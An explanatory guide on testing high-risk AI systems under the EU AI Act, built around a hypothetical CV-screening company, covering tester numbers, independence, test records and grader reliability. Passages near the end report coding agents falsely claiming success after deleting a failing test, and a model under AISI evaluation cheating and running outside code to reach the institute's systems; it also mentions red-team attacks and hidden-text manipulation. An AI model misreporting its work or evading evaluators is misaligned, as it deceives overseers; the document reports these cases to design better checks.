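N is the total number of problems, i is the number of testers, and λ (lambda) is the chance that one tester finds an average problem. Each tester misses a share 1 − λ of the problems, so the share that all i testers miss is (1 − λ)ⁱ. On average, λ was 0.31 and N was 41. λ ranged from about 0.12 for a large office software package to 0.58 for one group of experts.

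| Testers | λ = 0.12 | λ = 0.31 | λ = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 31% | 58% |
| 3 | 32% | 67% | 93% |
| 5 | 47% | 84% | 99% |
| 10 | 72% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 15 | 85% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

The middle column is the source of a popular rule that five testers are enough. But the rule depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows before testing starts. SIGCHI Bulletin's *How Many Users Does it Take to Change a Web Site?* (2001) mentions a study in which 18 users failed to find even half of a website's predicted problems, which means λ was below 4% by the same formula.

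Evaluators' skill can matter more than how many of them there are. In the 1993 data, three groups evaluated the same telephone banking system. λ was 0.21 for people without training in usability, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for usability specialists who also knew that kind of interface. According to the fitted curves, two evaluators from the last group would find 82% of the problems, while five untrained people would find 69%. For the CV company, this is a good reason to include someone who has worked in recruitment.

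The formula assumes that testers work independently, that finding one fault doesn't affect the chance of finding another, and that an average λ can represent all faults. The last assumption is the most doubtful for AI systems. Suppose a screener has 36 faults, 18 easy to find (λ = 0.5) and 18 hard (λ = 0.05). The average λ is 0.275, so the formula predicts that five testers will find 80% of the faults. They would actually find nearly all the easy ones but only about four of the hard ones, or 60% in total.

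Nielsen and Landauer also calculated when further testing stops being worth its cost. In their medium-sized example, the ratio of benefits to costs was highest with four evaluations, but each additional one up to the sixteenth still covered its cost. A provider that stops at the best ratio therefore stops too early, even on commercial grounds alone. The case for continuing is stronger in recruitment, where applicants bear most of the harm.

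Experiments with software developers have had more mixed results. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) studied 88 inspections of real code at the telecommunications company Lucent over 18 months. The researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each inspection team, and one or two teams to each piece of code. Team size made no significant difference to the number of defects found, although larger teams used more working hours.

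This result mainly concerns the choice between two reviewers and four. It doesn't show that one is enough, because the researchers stopped using single-reviewer, single-session inspections after seven, having found them ineffective. They also had to compare defects found per thousand lines, because nobody knew how many defects each piece of code contained. In a follow-up paper, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997), they reported a large amount of variation they had not yet explained. Who the reviewers are and what they are reading may well matter more than how many reviewers there are.

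Some evidence also favours using more testers. *More Testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2013) describes an experiment on manual software testing with 130 participants. Several testers working under time pressure together found more defects than one tester without time pressure. The CV company might therefore learn more from five people testing for two hours each than from one person testing for ten.

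However, somebody has to sort the reports. If five testers submit ten reports each, and 15 of the 50 are duplicates and ten are invalid, the company learns of 25 failures. At ten minutes a report, sorting takes more than eight hours, nearly as long as the testing. Mäntylä and Itkonen therefore recommend basing the number of testers on the share of duplicate and invalid reports and on how efficiently the organisation handles duplicates. In the Lucent inspections, only 13% of the issues that reviewers noted while preparing were true defects.

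Short sessions also can't reveal faults that take a long time to reach. In *How many individuals to use in a QA task*, Mäntylä, Petersen and Pfahl applied an optimisation model to data from university students and found that the best number of individuals depends on the total time available and on how the chance of finding each defect grows with time. If a fault appears only after an employer has closed a vacancy, reopened it and imported new applicants, five testers working in short sessions may all run out of time before reaching it.

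### Public exercises, diverse testers and automation

AI developers have tried recruiting very large numbers of testers. In August 2023, more than 2,000 visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, tested language models from eight companies. The models are long out of date, but the event made public red teaming widely known.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three later exercises, all held in 2024. The first, run with NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make factual errors and a film guide reveal plots. The second brought some of the highest scorers to a security conference to test office software. The third, run with a Singapore government agency, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages,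 and its results were useful for building new tests.

The paper argues that in-house teams cover too little because they often lack diversity and rely on the developer's own list of harms. This is plausible, since a tester who returned to work after caring for a parent may spot a problem with how a system treats career breaks that five young engineers would miss. But the paper gives few numerical results and doesn't compare a diverse team with a uniform one of the same size. Several of its authors belong to Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that ran the exercises.

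Some evidence from Microsoft suggests that the benefit varies. When its red team tested a Phi-3.5 model in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, protections from English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other three. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that this may not hold for languages with less training data. The finding also concerns refusals of harmful requests, so it is little evidence of whether a screener can interpret a Dutch diploma.

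Large crowds of testers can also be repetitive. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of the field, notes that crowdsourced attacks often follow a template and add little coverage. The CV company would probably gain more from six testers with different work histories than from sixty who had all read the same advice online.

Automation is another way to increase the number of attempts. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Automation helped most on tasks requiring systematic exploration, while people sometimes did better on tasks requiring creative reasoning. Successful manual attempts were often faster, by a factor of 5.2 in median cases. If the people who automated their attacks were also more skilled, part of the gap in success rates reflects skill. However, automated tools have become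 much stronger since April 2025.

The paper recommends that people develop the initial strategy and automated tools explore it systematically. Microsoft's team similarly uses an open-source tool that generates variations and scores the responses. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues relied on human experts in specialised fields such as medicine, where they found AI models less reliable as judges. At the CV company, a tester who suspects that the screener undervalues military experience could use a program to produce 500 CVs to test this. A recruiter should still judge a sample of the results, because a model used as the judge may make the same mistake as the screener.

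### Estimating what both teams missed

When two teams test the same version separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many failures remain. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

The CV company's own pair found 24 failures. Suppose the two outside testers find 18, of which 12 are also on the first list. The outside testers therefore found 12 of the first pair's 24 failures, or half. If they found half of all failures, their 18 represent a total of 36:

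estimated total = 24 × 18 / 12 = 36

Together the teams found 24 + 18 − 12 = 30 different failures, which leaves an estimated six that neither found. Nielsen and Landauer's method gives almost the same answer. It divides the number of different problems that two evaluations find between them by the average number that one finds, then subtracts the result from 2 to estimate λ. Here λ is 2 − 30/21 ≈ 0.57, and dividing the average of 21 by λ gives a total of about 37.

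Even if all the assumptions hold, chance makes this estimate imprecise. A 95% range for the total would extend from the 30 failures already found to about 43. More teams would narrow this range. In the usability data, the typical spread of the estimated total fell from 21% with four testers or evaluators to 9% with six.

A more serious problem is that the estimate usually runs low, because some failures are easier to find than others. Both teams find the easy ones, so the overlap is large, and the calculation treats this as a sign that few failures remain. Suppose the screener really has 56 failures:

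| | Number | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy failures | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10.5 |
| Hard failures | 40 | 10 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 56 | 24 | 18 | 12 |

These are averages, assuming that the teams work independently. The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 36, but 26 failures remain undiscovered instead of six. A third team would find about four new failures on average if the true total were 36, and five or six if it were 56, a difference too small to notice in one exercise.

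The overlap increases further if the teams have similar training and tools, or if they talk to each other during the exercise. The estimate doesn't cover failures outside the agreed scope, such as those in a mobile app that neither team may test.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on security and the other on unfair rankings, they may share few findings even if together they have found nearly everything. With no shared findings, the formula divides by zero. Porter and colleagues abandoned the method because their inspectors often found completely different defects. Careless matching also inflates the estimate, for example when one team reports "long CVs rank low", the other reports "page four ignored", and nobody notices that these are the same fault.

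The CV company should therefore give both teams the same scope, keep them apart until they have submitted their lists, and have one person match the findings. It can then record that probably at least six failures remain. That is a good reason to pay for another round of testing, preferably by people whose backgrounds differ from those of the first four. An estimate of zero would have been a weak reason to stop, because two teams can find the same easy failures and miss all the hard ones.

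## How separate testers must be from developers

The two outside testers in that exercise were useful partly because they hadn't built the screener. The AI Act doesn't require a provider to have testers who didn't build the system. Under Article 17, the CV-screening company's five developers could write the tests, run them and sign the results.

Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses. Its assessors may not have helped to develop that system, and it may not sell consultancy that would compromise their judgement. The Act has no comparable rule for people who test inside a provider. The omission looks deliberate, because the legislator did require independence for notified bodies.

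### What AESIA and the quality standard add

AESIA advises providers of every size to keep their testing teams separate from their design and development teams. Its guide says a testing team "must" exist but only recommends the separation. AESIA gives the same advice for monitoring after release, so the people who re-check 200 decisions a month shouldn't be developers either. The CV company already follows this advice, since its support staff do the re-checks.

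AESIA leaves quality assurance during development, under point (c) of Article 17, entirely to the development team, and design verification, under point (b), to the designers and their technical managers. A developer can therefore run automated tests continually without departing from the guide. The separate testers are for the results that the company will rely on under point (d). This division is sensible, although the same tests will often serve both development and point (d), and the guide doesn't explain where one ends and the other begins.

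The quality management standard is less strict. The 2025 draft of EN 18286, from CEN/CLC JTC 21, has no clause requiring testers to be separate from developers, so the person who wrote a recruitment system's ranking code could also lead its testing. The provider must name who is responsible for each process and assign supervision to people with relevant expertise and experience. Staff whose work affects quality must be competent through education, training or experience, and the provider must keep evidence of this. The provider must also consider how the system's purpose, its foreseeable misuse and its accessibility to people with disabilities affect the skills needed. A test lead who knows statistics but nothing about recruitment might therefore fall short.

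The draft mentions independent experts in a note, as one option for verifying how a provider controls risks to fundamental rights. It defines an audit as an independent process, but has no clause requiring internal audits and only recommends that management reviews consider them. If the final version kept this wording, a company whose developers test their own work could fully follow the standard and benefit from the presumption of conformity.

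Separation matters most for systems that no notified body examines, such as the CV screener. If the developers also do the testing, the same five people decide what the system should do, build it, test it and supply the evidence for the company's self-assessment. When a maker of face-recognition software uses a notified body, at least one outsider can object before release.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

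IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation, distinguishes three kinds of independence. A tester can have one without the others.

Technical independence means the testers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. Suppose the lead developer hires a freelance statistician who has never seen the screener. She designs her own tests, but the lead developer decides which features she may examine, edits her report and pays her from the development budget. She may well spot a mistaken assumption, but the managing director may never hear about it.

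Managerial independence means that people outside development decide what to test, how and when, and can report the results without the developers' approval. Suppose the test lead reports to the managing director and chooses every test, but wrote the system's ranking code last year and depends on the development budget for staff time. The developers can't suppress the findings, but the test lead will probably overlook the same things as when writing the code, and the developers can stop the testing by spending the money on something else.

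Financial independence means that the developers don't control the testing budget. The managing director might set aside €15,000 that can be spent only on tests, but if the lead developer chooses the tests and the system's own developers run them on paid overtime, the testing is no more independent than before.

An annex to IEEE 1012 describes five arrangements. The strictest, called "classical", has all three kinds of independence in full and is usual where a failure could kill people. The loosest, called "embedded", has very little of any kind, because the testers belong to the development organisation and work alongside the developers. A company of twelve will be close to the embedded arrangement whatever it does, because everyone's salary depends on the screener selling, including that of the managing director, to whom the test lead reports.

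### Effective challenge in US banks

In their 2011 guidance on models, American bank supervisors asked banks for "effective challenge", which they defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on the validators' incentives, competence and influence.

Validators have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and when pay and company culture reward finding problems. But the three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012 don't guarantee that validators are competent or have influence. Suppose the CV company hires a retired engineer with no connection to the product, a protected budget and complete freedom to report. He still can't challenge the developers effectively if he doesn't understand recruitment or if the managing director never reads his report.

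The bank guidance describes independence as a means to good validation, judged more by actions and outcomes than by reporting lines. It says developers may be the best people to do some of the validation, provided an independent party critically reviews their work. At the CV company, the developers could run the robustness test on 300 reworded CVs. The test lead could then reword 30 more without telling them and compare the results.

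An inspector can apply the same idea by asking for the last three changes the company made because a tester objected, instead of studying the organisation chart. If there haven't been any in several years, the product may be excellent, but more likely the testers have little influence.

### The case for separate testers

The argument for having other people test a system is that its developers tend to share the blind spots that caused a fault, and they gain if the system passes.

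Suppose a developer assumes that every CV lists the latest job first, and writes code that calculates experience from the top entry. The same developer then writes test CVs in that order, and the code passes every test. But when applicants list their oldest job first, the code misses their recent experience. More tests by the same developer won't reveal the fault, because they will rest on the same assumption.

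Developers can bias a test without being dishonest. Suppose a test of 500 applications allows up to 25 errors, and the system makes 20 clear errors and ten borderline ones. A tester who counts four of the borderline cases as errors reports 24 and passes the system, while one who counts seven reports 27 and fails it. Both can defend their decisions, but a developer who would have to spend the next month on repairs has a reason to judge borderline cases leniently.

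Developers' blind spots are a reason for technical independence, and what developers gain when the system passes is a reason for managerial and financial independence. Having two developers test each other's work helps somewhat with blind spots, but if they share a manager and a deadline, it does almost nothing about their incentive to pass the system.

Separation also matters more for tasks that require more judgement, such as labelling the answers, choosing the cases, examining the data and rating the severity of a red-team finding. Running an automated test with a fixed limit and known correct answers requires little judgement. If a company's separate testers have limited time, they should spend it on the tasks that require more.

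### What separation costs

A serious drawback of outside testers is that they know less about the system. The developer of a PDF reader knows that tables and text boxes cause trouble, while a newcomer may spend two days finding that out. Giving testers access to documents and letting them question the developers will reduce the problem. It still helps if testers first explore the product without guidance, since customers don't know how it works inside either. For tests of single components, the developers' knowledge usually matters more than separation.

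Handovers also take time. Suppose the CV company releases a new version every two weeks, and each handover takes the tester half a day and a developer two hours. That comes to almost 20 working days a year. But most of these releases need only the automated tests. If the company limits full handovers to its four retrained versions, the total falls to about three days, plus time for any large changes.

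A provider with only three developers can't form a separate testing team, so AESIA's advice to separate the teams "regardless of size" is hard to follow literally. It can realistically either buy a few days of outside testing or have the developers check each other's work. iTeh Standards, which sells technical standards, notes that ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, sorts them into types A, B and C by independence. Type C, the least independent, may belong to an organisation that also designs or makes what it inspects. Even for type C, the 2012 version generally doesn't allow the same person to make an item and inspect it. The same rule is a reasonable minimum for a company of three developers.

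Paying an outsider creates a new dependence, because a tester who wants next year's contract may hesitate to fail the product. Professional verifiers have rules to limit such conflicts. For example, the verification company Normec Verifavia undertakes in its *Impartiality Independence and Integrity Statement* (2026) not to provide consultancy or direct technical assistance to its clients. This prevents it from checking its own advice, but the client still pays the bill. A fixed fee, due whatever the result, removes the most direct pressure but not the tester's wish for repeat business.

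### Evidence from software projects

The evidence that separate testers produce better software is thin. Most of it is decades old and concerns conventional software.

NASA has the best-known independent review programme. The agency founded it in 1993, following recommendations from the Challenger disaster inquiry and the National Research Council. The programme has its own facility in West Virginia, and its core funding comes from the agency's safety office, so a project under review can't easily cut it. This arrangement is close to the classical form of independence in IEEE 1012. But NASA selects its most critical missions for review, which makes it difficult to compare them fairly with other missions. We also can't tell from the number of faults the reviewers found how many the developers would have found anyway.

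An earlier NASA study, *A Practical Experience with Independent Verification and Validation* (Page, McGarry and Card, 1984), compared two flight-dynamics projects that had independent verifiers with two similar past projects that didn't. Independent verification improved neither the development process nor the product. This is weak evidence against separating testers from developers, because with only two projects on each side, differences between the teams could have hidden a real benefit. Still, it suggests that separation doesn't guarantee better results.

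Arthur, Gröner and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Independent Verification and Validation* (1999). Two groups developed software from the same requirements, and only one had independent verifiers. That group's faults were detected earlier. But because there was only one group in each condition, the difference may be due to the people in the groups rather than the verifiers.

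Few controlled studies compare people testing their own code with people testing someone else's. The closest evidence concerns the two assumptions behind the argument about blind spots. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The researchers ran the same million tests on each program. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of those tests, far more than chance would produce. People working separately can therefore make the same mistake, presumably because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

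Work by Laura Leventhal, Barbee Teasley and colleagues in the 1990s suggests that testers can share a developer's bias even when they didn't write the program. Participants preferred to test inputs that a program should accept over inputs that it should reject. For the CV company, choosing a tester with a different background from the developer's, perhaps in recruitment, probably matters as much as choosing a different person.

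The University of Michigan's study of Epic's sepsis model shows the value of an outside test, but the researchers used different patients from the developer's, so the worse results may have come from the change of patients rather than the change of tester. The case for separation therefore rests mostly on the argument about incentives, which is plausible but has little measurement to support it. That is enough to justify cheap measures, but expensive ones only where undetected faults could do serious harm.

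### Outside evaluators at AI developers

In 2026, Anthropic, a developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The arrangement is voluntary and separate from the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but it is a useful comparison because Anthropic had to decide what outsiders may see and publish.

In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started to receive such access. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors,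 but that evaluators can read the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company.

Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment and office space. Their access to tools and systems is nearly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

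OpenAI has invited outside teams to test early versions of its models before release, and since GPT-4 it has let them use their own methods. The teams testing GPT-5 examined, among other things, whether it could deceive people, undermine oversight or help with cyberattacks. These tests require much less access than METR has at Anthropic, where METR staff can also use internal tools and systems.

Amodei calls evaluators such as METR "embedded" in a different sense from IEEE 1012. METR's staff work inside Anthropic but aren't part of it. They have strong technical independence because they didn't build the models. On financial independence, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models.

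Managerial independence is the weak point. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and no power over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of these people, since an auditor who has lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

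This criticism came out a month before the access began. The lack of a veto addresses part of it, but not the part about revocable access. An evaluator that takes no fee but can't work without the company's permission still depends on the company. METR has also evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without company involvement. This avoids that dependence, but an evaluator working this way can't see internal documents.

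Access to a developer's private reports can let testers make corrections that outsiders could not make from the public versions alone. In August, for example, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

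When METR published its own assessment in November, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Brinsa complains that the public received "the verdict without the evidence". Readers have to trust METR's judgement, so its independence matters even more than it would with full publication. EconoTimes reported Irene Solaiman of the AI platform Hugging Face as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

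According to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. An auditor who charges for this work will depend on the client's fee. METR avoids this dependence by taking no payment.

### Options for a company of twelve

The CV company can't expect METR to move in, but it can separate its testing from development in cheaper ways.

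Its developers can test each other's work. The two who wrote the PDF reader test the ranking model, and the three who built the model test the reader. This requires few extra resources and would probably have caught the assumption about the order of jobs. It works least well where all five share an assumption, such as that past recruiters' decisions were correct. Developers may also be reluctant to criticise a colleague harshly if that colleague will test their work the following week.

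The company can also keep the developers away from the test data. The test lead draws the sealed applications, has people outside development label the answers, and runs each candidate version on a separate computer. Only the test lead and the managing director should have the password to that computer, since the developers probably administer all the company's servers. If the screener copies each CV to the ordinary log server, the developers will have the whole test set after one run.

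A contracted tester gives the most separation for the money. The company has already planned to pay for eight days of outside help a year with its red-team exercises, and could add a few more for the yearly validation. The contract should settle these points in advance:

- The fee is fixed, and the company owes it whatever the result.
- The tester chooses at least half of the test cases and may question the developers.
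- The report goes directly to the managing director. The developers can correct factual errors in it but can't remove findings.
- The tester keeps a copy and may answer questions from a market surveillance authority.
- The tester doesn't repair the faults.

Under the draft of EN 18286, a company remains responsible for testing it outsources. It must set criteria for choosing the supplier, monitor the supplier's performance and keep records of both. Bias checks that use sensitive data must stay in-house because the company is not allowed to share that data.

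| Arrangement | Technical independence | Managerial independence | Financial independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers swap roles | Partial | None | None |
| Test lead controls a hidden test set | Good, if the test lead took no part in development | Good with respect to the developers, but not to the company | Only if the managing director protects the budget |
| Contracted tester | Good | Depends on the contract | Partial, because the company pays |

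The CV company would do best to start with the hidden test set, because it already employs a test lead and the extra cost is small. Swapping roles suits everyday changes, and the contracted tester suits the yearly validation and any change large enough to need a new conformity assessment.

None of this stops the managing director from releasing a version that failed. The company could require a written reason for every such release, with the test lead's objection attached, and bar anyone from editing the objection. The draft standard also suggests a confidential way for staff and contractors to report concerns, with protection from reprisals. In an office of twelve people, everyone would guess who had complained, so the company might name an outside lawyer as the contact.

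## What makes a test result usable as evidence

If the managing director of the CV-screening company overrules the test lead and releases a version that failed a test, someone may have to judge a year later whether that test was sound. They will have only what the company wrote down at the time.

### Producing a result and checking it

AESIA expects the testing team to generate evidence and also to validate the results. The test lead generates evidence by running the screener on 500 applications and saving the log, which shows 22 errors. To validate that result, a reviewer checks that it supports what the company wants to claim. The reviewer asks whether the "correct" answers really were correct, whether customers will get the version that the team tested, whether the applications covered the jobs that customers advertise, and whether the company set the 5% limit before the test. If the team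 tested the wrong version, even an accurately counted 4.4% error rate doesn't show how well the released version performs.

Software can produce convincing reports that are wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, AI systems that write and edit programs. One agent reported "Integration Tests Converted" after deleting a test that it had failed to convert. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions. If the CV company's developers use such an agent to maintain their automated tests, a release report could show no failures because the agent deleted a difficult test. Someone who didn't do the work should compare the list of tests with the previous release's, which takes a minute.

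### What a record must hold

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to include the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the data, the metrics, the test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The metrics must cover accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts. The provider must explain why its metrics suit the system, so the CV company has to justify counting missed suitable applicants separately from other errors.

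The word "all" prevents a provider from filing only the tests it passed. Read literally, it might also cover every automated run a developer starts while editing code, which would make the important reports hard to find. The provider can sensibly define in its procedures which runs produce a report, such as release tests, scheduled checks and retests, and keep only logs for the others, but this definition must not depend on the result.

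AESIA's minimum record contains the data and model versions, the expected and obtained results, and whether the test validates the aspect being tested. If the test doesn't validate it, the record also includes how critical the failure is. A retest must refer to the earlier tests that logged the error and describe the fix. The 2025 draft of EN 18286, from CEN/CLC JTC 21, adds a test plan with acceptance limits and reproducible conditions, and written evidence of the results, conclusions and necessary actions.

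The record below combines these requirements. It continues the earlier example in which rewording changed 12 of 300 decisions, twice the company's limit.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test and requirement | Test R7: rewording a CV without changing its meaning must not change the decision | Annex IV, draft standard |
| Model version | Screener 1.4 | Spanish guide |
| Data version | Set B: 300 reworded CVs, none of them from the earlier test | Spanish guide, Annex IV |
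| Conditions | Copy of the live server with live settings; 20 CVs run five times each gave identical decisions | Draft standard |
| Expected result | At most 6 decisions change (2%); limit set on 2 August 2027 | Spanish guide, draft standard |
| Obtained result | 5 decisions change (1.7%; 95% interval 0.7% to 3.8%) | Spanish guide |
| Verdict | Pass | Spanish guide |
| Criticality | None for this test; "high" for the earlier failure, which mostly affected people with unusual job titles | Spanish guide |
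| Earlier failed test | R7 on version 1.3, 20 August 2027: 12 decisions changed | Spanish guide |
| Fix | More varied job titles in the training data | Spanish guide |
| Conclusion and action | Version 1.4 may go to final validation; use 600 CVs next time | Draft standard |
| Signature | Test lead, 14 September 2027 | Annex IV |

The test lead asks for a larger sample next time because the interval extends to almost 4%, which a result recorded only as "pass" would not show.

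Article 18 of the Act requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after release. Under Annex IV, that documentation must describe the test data but need not include them, and the company would struggle to justify keeping applicants' CVs for that long under data protection law. It could keep the real CVs only while it needs them to check the version in use. After that, it could keep the description and a set of invented CVs that an inspector can still run through the system.

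### What a notified body may do with the evidence

The CV company assesses itself, but a maker of face-recognition software may have to convince a notified body. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body examines the technical documentation and can go well beyond it:

- Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate, but only as far as its task requires.
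- It may require the provider to supply more evidence or carry out more tests.
- If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
- It can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters if it gives reasons and has exhausted all other reasonable means. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

Suppose the face-recognition company reports a very low rate of false matches but, according to its records, tested nobody over 70. The notified body can ask for a test on older people. If the company responds with photographs of only 12 retired employees, the body can assemble a better sample and run the test itself. This is much easier if the test conditions are reproducible, because the body can then change only the people in the photographs.

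If the system doesn't comply, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. The provider may therefore spend months fixing a gap that a reviewer could have found before development.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies these powers over data, tests and models to products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. It also obliges notified bodies to accept the simplified documentation form for small and mid-sized firms, though they can still demand another test.

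### Checking the tests themselves

AESIA repeats a rule from ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, that an organisation must keep evidence that its measuring resources are fit for purpose. A factory does this by checking its scales against a known weight, and testers of AI systems can do something similar.

Where outputs vary between runs, as with a rented language model, each CV needs more than one run. Suppose a line of hidden text lifts a CV in one run out of ten. A single run would miss this 90% of the time, and testers would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of detecting it. They therefore have to record the number of runs and the rule for combining them. A rise caused by hidden text should count as a failure even if it occurs in only one run. The average over the runs is more suitable for measuring ordinary accuracy, because a real applicant gets only one run.

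Testers can also plant faults to see whether their tests catch them. A developer might prepare 20 copies of the screener with one fault in each. One copy ignores the right-hand column of a PDF, another deducts points for a career break, and a third stops reading after page three. The test lead runs the normal release tests without knowing what is wrong with each copy. If the tests catch 16 of the 20, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of 58% to 92%. The four missed faults are more useful than the percentage, since each one reveals a missing test. The percentage probably overstates how well the tests catch real faults, because people plant the kinds of fault they already know to look for.

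Buscemi and colleagues include controlled fault injection among their tests of resilience, where engineers break a component to see whether the system keeps working. Here, the test lead damages a copy of the system to check that the tests fail. In both cases, the company must keep the damaged copies away from its release server.

The same method works for human reviewers. When they re-check 200 decisions each month, the test lead could mix in 20 old ones that three recruiters have already judged wrong. If the reviewers catch 15 of the 20, they are missing a quarter of the errors. If they find ten errors among the 200 real decisions, there are probably about 13, an error rate of 6.7% instead of the declared 5%. Reviewers may also mark good decisions as wrong, which would make this estimate too high, so the test lead should also include some decisions already known to be right.

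The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating by AI models. Its staff compared the monitor's findings with examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many the monitor missed. Because the monitor could still miss some, they treated their counts of cheating as lower bounds.

AISI also describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Running a known correct solution first would expose most mistakes of this kind. At the CV company, the equivalent is an application that every recruiter would shortlist, and if the screener rejects it, the fault may be in the test.

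### Agreement between human raters

Some results depend on judgement. Suppose the screener also writes a short summary of each applicant, and the red team tries to make it produce harmful ones, such as summaries that guess at an applicant's health. Two raters independently label the same 200 summaries.

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 30 | 15 |
| Rater A: safe | 15 | 140 |

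They agree on 170 summaries, or 85%. But most of the summaries are safe, so the raters would often agree by luck. Each rater calls 45 of the 200 harmful, which is 22.5%. If they assigned their labels at random at that rate, both would say "harmful" 5.1% of the time and "safe" 60.1% of the time, making 65.1% agreement by chance after rounding. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

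kappa = (0.85 − 0.651) / (1 − 0.651) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa is only 0.57, despite 85% overall agreement, because the raters agreed on only half of the 60 summaries that at least one of them called harmful. The harmful share is 15% if both raters must call a summary harmful and 30% if one is enough. With a limit of 20%, whether the system passes would depend on which rule applies, and the company may never have written that down.

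Kappa drops when one label is rare. If both raters had called 5 summaries harmful and 165 safe, and had split the other 30 evenly, they would still agree on 85%, but kappa would be only 0.17. Kappa is also a poor guide to why raters disagree. If rater A had called all 30 disputed summaries harmful in the original example, kappa would be 0.58, almost unchanged, even though rater A would be applying a stricter standard than rater B. The company should therefore record all four counts.

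When kappa is low, the labelers usually need clearer instructions, with examples, and a fresh set of summaries to label. The labels can still be wrong when kappa is high, because two people who have learned the same bad rule can agree perfectly.

Red teams have had trouble for years agreeing on what counts as a successful attack. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published a collection of 38,961 attacks on language models by paid volunteers. When several people rated the success of a sample of these attacks, their agreement was low, with a multi-rater kappa of about 0.3. The models are now obsolete, but people still have to decide whether an attack succeeded.

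### AI models as graders

A rater who spends two minutes on each summary takes nearly seven hours to label 200. A language model can grade thousands in that time, but its errors need measuring too.

Suppose a third person settles the 30 disputed labels, which leaves 45 harmful summaries and 155 safe ones. The AI grader flags 36 of the 45, or 80%, and wrongly flags 8 of the 155, or 5.2%. The company then runs it on 2,000 ordinary summaries, and it flags 240, or 12%. A simple correction allows for both kinds of error:

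true rate ≈ (0.12 − 0.052) / (0.80 − 0.052) ≈ 0.09

About 180 of the summaries are probably harmful. Almost 40% of the grader's flags are false alarms, and it has missed nearly 40 harmful summaries.

This correction assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on ordinary summaries as on the red team's, which may be untrue. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) reported that changing only the style of a model's answers could raise the share of harmful answers that a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. Some attacks made certain graders classify every harmful answer as safe. The company should have a person check a random sample of ordinary summaries, including some that the grader did not flag. It should repeat the comparison whenever the screener or the grader changes.

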